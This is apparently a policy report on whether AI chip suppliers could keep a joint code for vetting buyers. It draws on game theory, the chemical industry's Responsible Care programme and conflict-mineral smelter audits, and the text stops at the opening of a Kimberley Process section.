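# Industry-wide codes for vetting buyers: lessons for AI chip suppliers

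## Why screening buyers alone is costly, and what a joint code changes

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on AI chips, specialised processors that only a handful of firms supply. Each firm can vet its own buyers and refuse some, such as a front for an organisation that may not legally own the chips, or a buyer who wants them for cyberattacks. Because there are so few suppliers, they could in principle also agree on conditions that every buyer must meet. Such an agreement is a supplier code, a common standard that competing firms adopt for vetting their customers or their sources. Several older industries have one. It is less clear whether chip suppliers could maintain one, since each would profit from breaking it and competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

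### The cost of checking and the cost of refusing

In unilateral screening, a supplier vets its buyers and refuses some of them while its rivals do not. The supplier pays for the checks and loses revenue from the orders it turns down. A joint code removes the cost of checking fairly easily, but the lost revenue is much harder to eliminate.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes a buyer's identity, its owners and its intended use of the product. Suppose that five suppliers serve the same 1,000 buyers and that a proper check costs $20,000 (all sums in this example and the next are illustrative). If every supplier vets every buyer, the industry spends 5 × 1,000 × $20,000 = $100 million, and four-fifths of that money buys information that another firm already has. One shared check per buyer costs $20 million in total, so each supplier's bill falls from $20 million to $4 million. As long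 as the shared checks are adequate, this part of a code needs little enforcement, because a firm that drops out has to pay for its own checks.

A lost sale is an order that a screening supplier refuses and a rival fills. The supplier gives up its margin, and the risky buyer gets the product anyway, so the refusal makes no one safer. Sharing the cost of checks does not prevent lost sales and may make the problem slightly worse, because every supplier then knows which buyers the others are turning away. The shared check saves each supplier $16 million, but a single big order may be worth several times that.

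### Refusal as a game between two suppliers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why the problem of lost sales is so hard to solve. Suppose there are two suppliers, A and B, and one risky buyer whose order would bring $100 million in margin. If either supplier sells, each suffers $60 million in expected harm, for example because a disaster leads legislators to impose expensive rules on the whole industry, including the supplier that refused the order. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $600 million counts as $60 million.

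If both refuse, each gets 0. If A sells alone, A earns $100 million and loses $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million, while B loses $60 million. If both are willing to sell, they split the order, so each earns $50 million and loses $60 million, for a net loss of $10 million. The table gives A's result first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −60, +40 |
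| A sells | +40, −60 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to refuse, selling brings A +40 and refusing brings 0, so A should sell. If A expects B to sell, selling brings −10 and refusing brings −60, so A should still sell. Selling is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sell and lose 10, although both would have got 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refuse does not change it, because each firm still does better by breaking the promise.

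Whether suppliers face this dilemma depends on the size of the harm. Below $50 million per firm, two suppliers do better if both sell than if both refuse, so they have no shared interest in refusing and only an outsider would want them to. Above $100 million, a supplier whose rival refuses does better to refuse as well. A voluntary code is useful between these amounts, where both suppliers would gain if both refused but neither can rely on the other to do so.

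However, suppliers meet repeatedly. Risky buyers keep turning up, and a firm that sells to one today may be worse off later as a result. Let δ (delta) be the weight that a firm places on the next period compared with the present one. With δ = 0.9, a dollar next period counts as 90 cents now, and a dollar in the period after that counts as 81 cents. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the firms will stop meeting in the market. Suppose that each supplier refuses risky buyers for as long as the other does, but once the other has sold to one, sells in every later period.

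If A keeps to the rule, it gets 0 in every period. If A breaks it, A gains 40 now and then loses 10 in each period that follows, because both firms will be selling. The value today of those losses is 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ and so on, which adds up to 10δ/(1 − δ). Refusal holds if the losses are at least as large as the gain:

40 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 40 − 40δ ≤ 10δ, so δ ≥ 40/50 = 0.8. Firms can therefore sustain refusal without outside help if and only if they value the next period at 80% or more of the present one.

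If a firm must pay a penalty of 30 when it breaks the rule, its immediate gain falls from 40 to 10. The condition becomes 10 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ), which lowers the threshold for δ from 0.8 to 0.5. A penalty of 40 would eliminate the gain, so patience would no longer matter. Secrecy raises the threshold. If B learns of A's sales only after A has made two of them, A collects 40 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. Audits and disclosure are therefore useful even where everyone has agreed on the rules.

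A high δ makes refusal possible but does not guarantee it. Two suppliers that each expect the other to sell will go on selling, however patient they are, and a written code can help by changing both expectations at once. The penalty is harder to provide. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws on the same theory and gives old examples of groups that punished their own members. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats. Modern companies cannot destroy a rival's property, antitrust law restricts fines and boycotts, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave.

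### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The US chemical industry's experience is close to an experiment on whether a code can work without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the shares of other chemical companies fell along with Union Carbide's. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of the public with a favourable view of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. As in the game, one firm's conduct was hurting all of them. In October 1989 their trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a code called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

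According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members agreed to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, some of which covered auditing suppliers and customers. The codes prescribed activities but let each firm set its own targets. For instance, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of its waste but could decide by how much. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

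To see whether this changed anything, King and Lenox assembled federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount predicted by its size and industry. Large, well-known firms were more likely to be members, as one might expect given their reputations, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a scheme that does not screen its members attracts those who most need the cover it provides.

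Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so their evidence of harm is weak, but there is no evidence of benefit. Over the same decade the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while improving more slowly than firms that had made no commitment.

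Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised a serious objection to this method in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Because firms choose whether to join, a plain comparison can be biased in either direction. It makes the programme look worse than it is if companies that find pollution hard to reduce join to learn from others, and better than it is if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway. The version with controls for fixed differences was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Some of the production data was also very noisy. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

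Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used factors that affect a firm's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. It covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and its result is worse for the programme than that of the study it set out to correct. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme, in a period when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. An earlier draft, with a smaller sample, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in air pollution under some specifications. The size of the effect evidently depends on the data and the method, but neither version found that the programme helped.

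The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents. A likely explanation is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people. A code that spreads good practice may be enough where a firm already wants the result, but refusing a profitable buyer looks much more like the emissions case.

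The industry did reform Responsible Care. It responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

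The measured effects of certification are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but that may not mean much if the procedures contain no demanding target.

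The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events since 2017. These figures cover only members, with no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the fall is due to the programme and how much to a general trend. The same problem applies to the industry's reductions in the 1990s.

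Some evidence suggests that expulsion matters. Lenox summarises his 2003 study with Jennifer Nash, which compared four trade-association programmes using more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme attracted the more polluting firms, while another attracted the cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the others had none. Lenox rightly presents the link as speculation, because the study covered only four programmes and they may have differed in many other ways.

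The contrast is sharper with US nuclear power. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one of those cases ordered a shutdown. It also had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. The limited competition matters for any code about buyers, because it meant that a nuclear operator that spent more on safety was in little danger of losing sales to a careless rival.

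A chemical company that honoured Responsible Care bore some extra cost but did not lose orders to competitors. A chip supplier that refuses a buyer gives up the whole margin on the order, so the temptation to cheat on a joint code is probably stronger than the one Responsible Care failed to contain. But rivals may notice a large delivery to a known buyer more easily than a chemical plant's failure to improve.

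### Voluntary codes as clubs

If a code mainly protects the reputation of a whole industry, a selfish firm does best to be a free rider, benefiting from the protection without joining. Codes exist anyway partly because some firms have more at stake than others. Lenox argues that large companies with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, kept Responsible Care going because its collapse would have hurt them most.

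The political scientists Potoski and Prakash give a more general answer in *Green Clubs* (2013), which treats a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is one that many people can use at once without using it up, but that the provider can withhold from those who do not pay, such as an uncrowded toll road. A voluntary code's club good is its brand, which any number of members can display but non-members cannot. A member's main expense is obeying the rules. The brand is valuable because customers, investors and regulators cannot easily tell which firms behave well.

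In the earlier game, suppose that membership of a respected code is worth $30 million per period to each supplier, perhaps because governments and large customers prefer to deal with members. Suppose also that a firm caught selling to a refused buyer loses this benefit from the next period onwards. The condition for refusal becomes δ ≥ 40/(50 + 30) = 0.5. In this example, the prospect of losing the benefit deters cheating as much as an immediate fine of $30 million, and nobody has to collect it. This works only if membership brings a real benefit and members who cheat lose it.

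Potoski and Prakash argue that a club's effect depends mostly on how demanding its standards are and what "swords" it has to keep members honest, namely outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Stricter standards make the club's brand more valuable but deter firms for which the cost exceeds the reward, so a strict club may have very few members. A lax club can enrol every firm without changing how any of them behaves. Nash found a related pattern in clubs run by government agencies, where the programmes that offered the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. She and her co-author, Cary Coglianese, attribute this to the way those programmes are designed.

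The theory has some support. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires an outside audit for certification, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010. Potoski and Prakash report evidence from several rich and poor countries that it modestly improves environmental performance, but they count Responsible Care among the notable failures. They also warn that a code's sponsors may want it chiefly to head off legislation. In the game, the $60 million of harm came from the threat of legislation, which suppliers could reduce by turning risky buyers away or by persuading legislators that they were doing so.

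Low membership is a more serious defect in a code for vetting buyers than in an environmental code. Factories that cut their emissions reduce pollution even if others stay dirty, but ten suppliers that refuse a dangerous buyer achieve very little if an eleventh has the product in stock and is willing to sell. Expulsion does not help with a firm that never joined, and Lenox regards such firms as harder to deal with than members that fall short of the code.

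### Five questions for the cases

Conflict minerals, rough diamonds, project finance and DNA synthesis have each produced a common code, under very different conditions. Five questions make them comparable.

- What does the code vet? A firm that rejects a source can usually buy elsewhere at a somewhat higher price, whereas a firm that rejects a customer or a borrower loses the revenue. A code that works for sources may therefore fail for buyers.
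- Who pays for the checks? Members may each do their own or share one, and the bill may fall on the firm under inspection.
- Who can defect? A defector is a supplier, inside or outside the code, that sells to buyers the code would refuse. It matters how many such firms there are, how much they could supply, and how soon anyone would notice.
- Who punishes a breach, and with what? King's later list of what effective programmes share begins with pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation. A law or government sanction that applies when firms ignore a voluntary code is a backstop, and Responsible Care had none in the years that King and Lenox studied.
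- What did the code achieve? Numbers of members and audits are easy to find and say little by themselves. Better evidence compares members with similar firms outside, or tracks whether the forbidden trade shrank or only moved to another seller.

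## Conflict minerals: one audit of each smelter, shared by all buyers

Manufacturers use tin in solder, tantalum in the capacitors of phones and computers, tungsten in cutting tools, and gold in electronics and jewellery. Some of the ore comes from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups charge miners for access, take fees from traders and run roadblocks on the routes out. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the number of such groups at about 120 in 2020. A company that buys a circuit board may be helping to fund one of them, and couldn't tell from the board itself.

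The electronics industry and several others responded with a shared audit of smelters, the plants that turn ore into metal. Their code vets suppliers rather than buyers, so a phone maker doesn't lose a sale when it drops a suspect tin smelter. The case mainly shows how far competitors can share the cost of checking, and what a shared audit misses.

### A duty to disclose

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to make companies report on the four minerals. The resulting rule (SEC 2012) applied from 2013, and the first reports were due in May 2014. It covers companies that file reports with the SEC and whose products need any of the four minerals to work or to be made. These companies must first make a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If the minerals might have come from Congo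 or one of its nine neighbours, and might not be scrap, the company must investigate their source and chain of custody and publish a fuller report.

The law does not forbid buying from a militia. A company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict only has to report this and faces no penalty (Kavanagh, *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*). Congress was relying on embarrassment, so the original rule also made companies name any products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 an appeals court held that this requirement violated companies' right to free speech but left most of the rule in place.

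After the final judgment in 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that made the country-of-origin inquiry but skipped the investigation. The statement does not bind the commissioners, who could still bring a case. The law firm Skadden, in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), reports no notable regulatory change since then. US companies must still ask where their minerals come from and publish a short answer, but in practice the SEC does not enforce the requirement to investigate further.

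The U.S. disclosure requirements for conflict minerals may end altogether. In March, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives sent the full chamber a bill to repeal them (*To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure requirements*, 2026). In June, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end, revise or waive the requirements. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) has also urged the administration to end them. The president has announced no decision.

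Most companies still filed the fuller report after 2017, according to *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Philips was still filing one this May (*Conflict Minerals Report*, 2026). The number of companies filing anything fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. That is a slow decline for a rule with so little enforcement. Once a company has built the system and its customers expect answers, stopping may be more trouble than continuing.

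European law also keeps up the pressure. Since January 2021 an EU regulation has required importers of the four minerals to carry out due diligence on supplies from conflict-affected and high-risk areas. Both the US and the EU rules lean on guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The guidance is not binding in itself, but more than 50 governments have committed to promoting it. It has five steps:

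1. Set up a sourcing policy, with staff, records and supplier contracts to support it.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Manage those risks, by correcting them or by suspending or dropping the supplier.
4. Have an independent auditor check the companies at control points in the chain.
5. Report publicly on all of this.

### Why the audits focus on smelters

The fourth step depends on choosing the right point in the supply chain to look. Congo alone has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals, many of them small pits worked by hand. Many thousands of manufacturers are at the other end of the chain. The smelters and refiners between the mines and the manufacturers (called "smelters" from here on) are far fewer.

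Smelters are also the last firms that can tell where the material came from. A smelter receives ore in identifiable lots, with papers from a seller, but the metal it produces looks the same whatever its origin, so nobody can then tell Congolese tin from Indonesian tin. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), the industry body that runs the audits, calls smelters the "pinch point" of the supply chain. A pinch point is the stage with the fewest firms, where one check covers the most trade.

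Members of two electronics and technology associations founded the RMI in 2008, two years before Dodd-Frank. Its members now include car and aerospace companies, and chip companies use it to vet their own suppliers. Its audit programme is called the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process.

### How a smelter joins the list and leaves it

A smelter that wants to take part signs confidentiality agreements and submits a list of its purchases and stocks over the audit period, usually a year. The RMI's audit manager then asks approved audit firms for bids and picks one. The smelter pays for the audit but has no say in who does it, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three times in a row. These precautions are sensible because an auditor who depends on the client for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

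The visit usually lasts one to three days, and the smelter knows the date in advance. The auditors interview staff, tour the plant and trace a sample of purchases back through transport and export papers. They disclose half the sample beforehand and the other half when they arrive, so the smelter cannot prepare only the files it expects them to check.

The auditors also calculate a mass balance, which compares what went into the plant with what came out. In an invented example, a tin smelter starts the year with 50 tonnes of ore, buys 400 tonnes with proper papers and ends with 30 tonnes, so it has processed 420 tonnes. If the ore is 60% tin, it yields at most 252 tonnes of metal. If the smelter sold 300 tonnes of metal and its metal stock did not change, at least 48 tonnes came from undeclared ore. To hide a large undocumented supply, a smelter would also have to falsify its sales.

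A review committee reads the auditor's report and votes on the result. A smelter that passes goes on the public conformant list, which every buyer may rely on. One that falls short has 60 days to supply what is missing, and the auditor and committee then have 30 days to review it. If the smelter still fails, or repeats an earlier fault, the RMI shuts it out of the programme for six months. Smelters can appeal, and those that commit to a longer, public correction plan appear on a separate list. Most conformant smelters need a new audit every year, but some low-risk ones need one only every three years.

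This is stricter than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, when the chemical industry's association expelled nobody. But the RMI's only real penalty is delisting, which hurts a smelter only if its customers care. Delisting is also ambiguous, since a smelter may disappear from the list because it failed its audit, quit, closed or changed its business. Members can look up some of the details in a private database, but the public can see only that the name is gone.

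The RMI acknowledges a more serious limitation. The audit tests whether a smelter has adequate systems and follows them, but does not certify that any particular batch of metal is conflict-free. The smelter decides which areas count as high-risk, using its own written procedure. Auditors may question whether that procedure is reasonable, but if it is, the RMI tells them not to judge its conclusions. A smelter that classes all its sources as low-risk faces a lighter review, which creates an incentive to understate risk. The auditor's questions about the procedure are the main defence against this.

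### Passing the answers down the chain

A list of conformant smelters helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer knows which smelters its metal came from. Most do not, because they buy components and may be many steps removed from any smelter. The RMI therefore offers a free standard questionnaire, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. A phone maker sends it to the firm that makes its circuit boards, which sends it to the firm that makes the capacitors, and so on until it reaches a company that buys directly from a smelter and can name it. The suppliers then pass the names back to the phone maker, which compares them with the conformant list. More than 80% of the companies that file with the SEC mention using the template. Vistance Networks, for instance, used it for its inquiry into its 2025 products.

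A capacitor maker with 200 customers can fill in one form instead of 200 different questionnaires. Competitors can also share an audit without revealing their sources to each other. Smelters treat the identity of their mines as a trade secret, so they disclose it only to the auditor, and RMI members see origin data by country or risk group.

The weak point is that each firm in the chain reports on itself and relies on its suppliers for answers. In a random sample of 100 filings from 2023, GAO found that about 63% of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of those that then investigated further, about 62% said they could not determine the source, compared with 53% for 2022 in an earlier GAO review. The samples are small, so the difference between the years may be noise, but in both years most of the companies that investigated further could not determine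 the source, even after a decade of practice.

Audit programmes also recognise one another. The London Bullion Market Association audits gold refiners, and the Responsible Jewellery Council certifies firms from the mine to the shop. The RMI accepts a gold audit by either body in place of its own, and both accept the RMI's audit for the conflict part of their standards. A refiner that serves banks, jewellers and electronics companies can meet the shared conflict requirement with one audit instead of three. Refiners could exploit this by picking the most lenient programme, which is presumably why the recognition covers only that requirement.

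### What sharing saves

If 400 buyers each audited the same 300 smelters, they would carry out 120,000 audits. A shared scheme needs 300. The RMI has grown, and *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*, a 2026 presentation by Gabos, puts its membership at more than 500 companies. With 500 buyers and the same round figure for smelters, separate audits would total 150,000, while a shared scheme would still need 300.

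An audit costs about $6,000–7,000 on average, according to *Costs and Value of Due Diligence in Mineral Supply Chains*, a position paper for the OECD (Gillard and Abelson, 2021). At $6,500 each, 150,000 audits would cost $975 million and 300 would cost just under $2 million. Members also pay the RMI an annual fee, which in 2021 was $7,500 for companies with revenue below $9 billion and $15,000 for larger ones. Fees for 500 members would add $3.75 million to $7.5 million, bringing the total for the shared scheme to less than $10 million a year.

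The comparison overstates the number of audits the scheme saves. Without sharing, most buyers would more realistically check nothing, since 150,000 audits would mean more than one audit team a day at each smelter. Most manufacturers also do not use all 300 smelters, and a smelter has little reason to admit a company it has never dealt with. If each buyer audited only a third of the smelters, there would be 50,000 audits, still 167 times as many as the shared scheme needs.

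### What compliance cost, and who paid

The SEC forecast in 2012 that companies would spend $3–4 billion to begin complying and $207–609 million a year after that. The House Financial Services Committee letter cites a 2015 press report that put actual spending at $709 million and six million hours of staff time. That is about a fifth of the initial dollar forecast, but the SEC had expected about 6,000 companies to be affected, and only 1,321 filed in the first year. Spending per filing company was therefore around $540,000, within the $500,000–670,000 that the forecast implied. The SEC's total seems to have been too high mainly because it greatly overestimated the number of companies affected, although the comparison is loose because the forecast also included costs at suppliers.

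A European study by Blome and colleagues (2016) gives similar figures. Large manufacturers and other downstream companies reported spending about €270,000 to set up their checks and €535,000 a year to run them. Firms with fewer than 250 employees reported €32,000 and €57,000. Gillard and Abelson warn that some in the industry dispute the numbers and treat them as a rough indication.

These sums are far larger than the $6,500 cost of an audit because most of the money goes on finding out which smelters are in the product. Each company still has to do this for itself, by chasing suppliers and comparing their answers. A firm that vets its direct customers would avoid much of that work, at least until a customer resells.

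Smelters normally pay for their own audits, but a fund that RMI members support covers a smelter's first audit, and the RMI pays 75% of repeat audits for some plants with little capacity. There is less help further up the chain. Two German government studies estimated that due diligence in Rwanda costs 2–4% of the minerals' export value. Much of that pays for the ore-tagging scheme, which gets 97% of its income from miners, traders and exporters and less than 1% from the manufacturers that use its information. Exporters reportedly deduct the levy from what they pay their suppliers, so some of the cost falls on people who dig ore by hand.

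Miners and traders told Gillard and Abelson that they generally could not recover the cost by charging more, and that the only benefit they saw was access to the market. One study of Congolese mines did find higher prices at sites that had passed an inspection, but inspectors may simply have reached the mines closer to trading towns. The OECD paper concludes that the firms with the thinnest margins carry a disproportionate share of the burden. This happened because large manufacturers set the requirements that small miners had to meet.

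### When the tags were wrong

A smelter can show an auditor where its ore came from only if somebody recorded it at the mine. For tin, tantalum and tungsten in central Africa, most of this recording has been done through the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), set up by two metal-industry associations. By 2021 it had reached about 2,250 mine sites and 80,000 miners. Government agents attach a bar-coded tag to each bag of ore at the mine and another when a trader processes it, and they record both in logbooks. ITSCI also estimates how much each mine can plausibly produce. If a mine that can produce 5 tonnes a month sends out 20 tonnes of tagged ore, the other 15 must have come from somewhere else.

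In April 2022 the campaigning organisation Global Witness reported that ore from mines that had not passed inspection, including some that armed groups occupied, was leaving North and South Kivu on a serious scale with tags from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the accusations, but UN investigators have also reported that smugglers used the paperwork of tagging schemes to launder ore into the official supply. The Responsible Minerals Initiative later withdrew its recognition of ITSCI. It now lists two other mine-level schemes as recognised, Better Mining and the CRAFT Standard, and mentions ITSCI only as an organisation that may offer support.

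ITSCI's funding may have contributed to the problem. Most of its money comes from levies on the tonnage it tags, so it loses income when it suspends a suspicious mine and gains income when a mine's output rises implausibly. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately ignored problems, and tracing schemes do record them. One that works in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi logged 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and rated 159 as highly serious. Still, although the RMI took care to stop smelters from choosing their own auditors, those auditors relied on a tagging scheme that had a financial interest in the volume of trade.

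Buyers made matters worse by relying on the tags alone. An OECD review in 2018 had already found companies doing this, when they were meant to use ITSCI's information in their own investigations. A shared check encourages this because each firm assumes that the check is sound when everyone else is using it. If the check fails, it fails for all of them. If 500 buyers checked separately, some would be careless, but they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake about the same mine.

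The smelter audit could not have caught most of this. An auditor who traces a false tag finds a complete set of papers. The mass balance is also correct, because the smelter did buy the ore it declared.

War then made tagging unworkable in parts of eastern Congo, because the scheme relies on Congolese government agents to tag the bags and rebels had replaced the government there. M23, a rebel group that UN investigators say the Rwandan army supports, reappeared in late 2021 and expanded through North Kivu. By December 2023 the investigators reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of the province. In spring 2024 M23 seized the mines around Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of tantalum ore, and UN experts later estimated that it was collecting about $800,000 a month from the trade there. In early 2025 M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of the two Kivu provinces.

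The ore still reaches the market. UN investigators found that some of it is smuggled into Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports rose by 50% in 2023. Once smugglers have mixed it with Rwandan ore, a smelter may receive it with Rwandan papers. In May 2024 an industry association warned the smelters in its audit programme about this risk. It also reminded them that the OECD guidance calls on companies to stop dealing with suppliers where there is a reasonable risk of supporting armed groups. That was the right advice, but a smelter can follow it only if it can tell smuggled ore from Rwandan ore.

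### Buyers who ask nothing

A smelter that leaves the programme, or never joins, can still sell its metal. Whether it should bother with the list comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of due diligence as a share of the smelter's sales, *s* the share of its sales that goes to customers who insist on a listed smelter, and *d* the discount it would have to accept to sell that metal to someone else. Staying on the list pays if

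*s* × *d* ≥ *c*

If due diligence costs 2% of sales and 40% of sales go to demanding customers, the discount *d* has to be at least 5% for the list to be worth joining. If other buyers pay the full price, *d* is zero and the list is not worth joining, however many demanding customers there are.

Gillard and Abelson report that many buyers accept minerals without due diligence at an equal or lower price, which suggests that the discount is small and sometimes absent. Regulation helps by increasing *s*. Gabos reports that the European Commission has recognised the RMI's standards for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold under the EU regulation. This gives smelters that want European customers another reason to take part.

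Smuggled gold can sell at a premium instead of a discount. Gold is valuable and easy to carry and melt, and some traders pay more than the market price because they use it to move money. Legal export from Congo is also expensive. The non-governmental organisation IMPACT estimated that taxes, fees and transport cost 12% or 19% of the gold's value, depending on the province. IMPACT ran a project to buy gold from small Congolese mines through legal channels at a transparent price, but it could not match smugglers' prices. It estimated in 2020 that 98% of the gold from such mines left the country illegally. Most of it goes to Dubai through neighbouring countries, and much of the demand comes from jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC rule does not cover.

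The electronics companies have nevertheless kept their code, because these sales do not hurt them. A phone maker in California loses no customers when a jeweller in Dubai buys smuggled gold. So the code can last for years while much of the forbidden trade continues outside it. A code for vetting buyers would not have that protection, because its members would lose sales.

### Did violence fall?

Congress hoped that armed groups would fight less if they earned less from minerals. GAO tested this with monthly data on violent events in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared the territories that Dodd-Frank was most likely to affect with others nearby, before and after the law passed in July 2010. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between territories and of anything that affected all of them in the same month. GAO also controlled for mineral prices, rainfall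 and earlier violence.

GAO found no sign that violence had fallen, and it had spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43–95% higher than before the law. GAO also compared each of eight neighbouring countries with an artificial counterpart built from data on similar countries, and found that the law had probably made no difference there. The SEC objected to parts of the method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

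Academic studies had already reported similar results. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found that, in the years before 2013, the law increased looting and violence against civilians and shifted battles towards gold areas. Stoop and colleagues (2018) found that a territory with a typical number of gold mines had more fighting, looting and attacks on civilians after the law passed. Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled in the period to 2016.

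These studies offer two explanations. Tin, tantalum and tungsten became harder to sell without papers, so armed groups moved to gold, or robbed civilians to replace the income they had lost. Miners also lost their jobs, and unemployed miners are easier for militias to recruit. Bloem found 42–51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers had visited. Many foreign companies reacted to the law by avoiding the region altogether, which was cheaper than checking individual mines there. The RMI advises against this, but its advice does not make the checks any cheaper. Any code that makes one group of partners expensive to vet will tempt firms to refuse the whole group.

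It is hard to attribute all this to the law alone, because in September 2010, two months after it passed, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for six months. GAO, following the earlier research, used the ban to help define which territories the law affected. The estimates for the early years therefore combine the effect of the US law with that of a ban that abruptly put miners out of work. The estimates for the later years have a similar problem, since M23's campaigns were concentrated in North Kivu, one of the affected provinces, and controls for past violence can only partly account for a new war.

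A study by Baik and colleagues (2024) avoids some of the confusion by starting from 2014, when companies first had to file their reports. After that, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. This fits the other results, because the sudden boycott and the ban did harm early on, while slower tracing efforts may have done some good later where the minerals were traceable.

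Evidence from the mines suggests the same. A 2020 study of similar mining communities found that households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers than those in areas without them, but did not feel any safer. Researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks were interfering at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites. Tracing probably explains some of that gap, but gold would attract more armed men than the other minerals anyway.

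Judging a disclosure rule by the level of violence is also harsh. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule to reduce the fighting much by itself, because the causes of the conflict include ethnic tension, weak government and the interests of neighbouring states. Armed groups can also tax crops, charcoal and road traffic. A fairer test is whether these groups now earn less from tin, tantalum and tungsten than they otherwise would. Until M23's advance they probably did, but miners suffered considerably as a result.

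## The Kimberley Process: governments that trade diamonds only with members

A smelter that drops off the conflict-minerals list can still sell its metal to buyers who don't check. Governments tried to prevent such sales of rough (uncut) diamonds through the Kimberley Process. Under its rules, a rough diamond may cross a border only with a government certificate, and members may not trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union counts as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

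Like the smelter audit, the scheme vets sources. The difference is that states do the checking and can shut each other out.

### From a campaign to a treaty-like scheme

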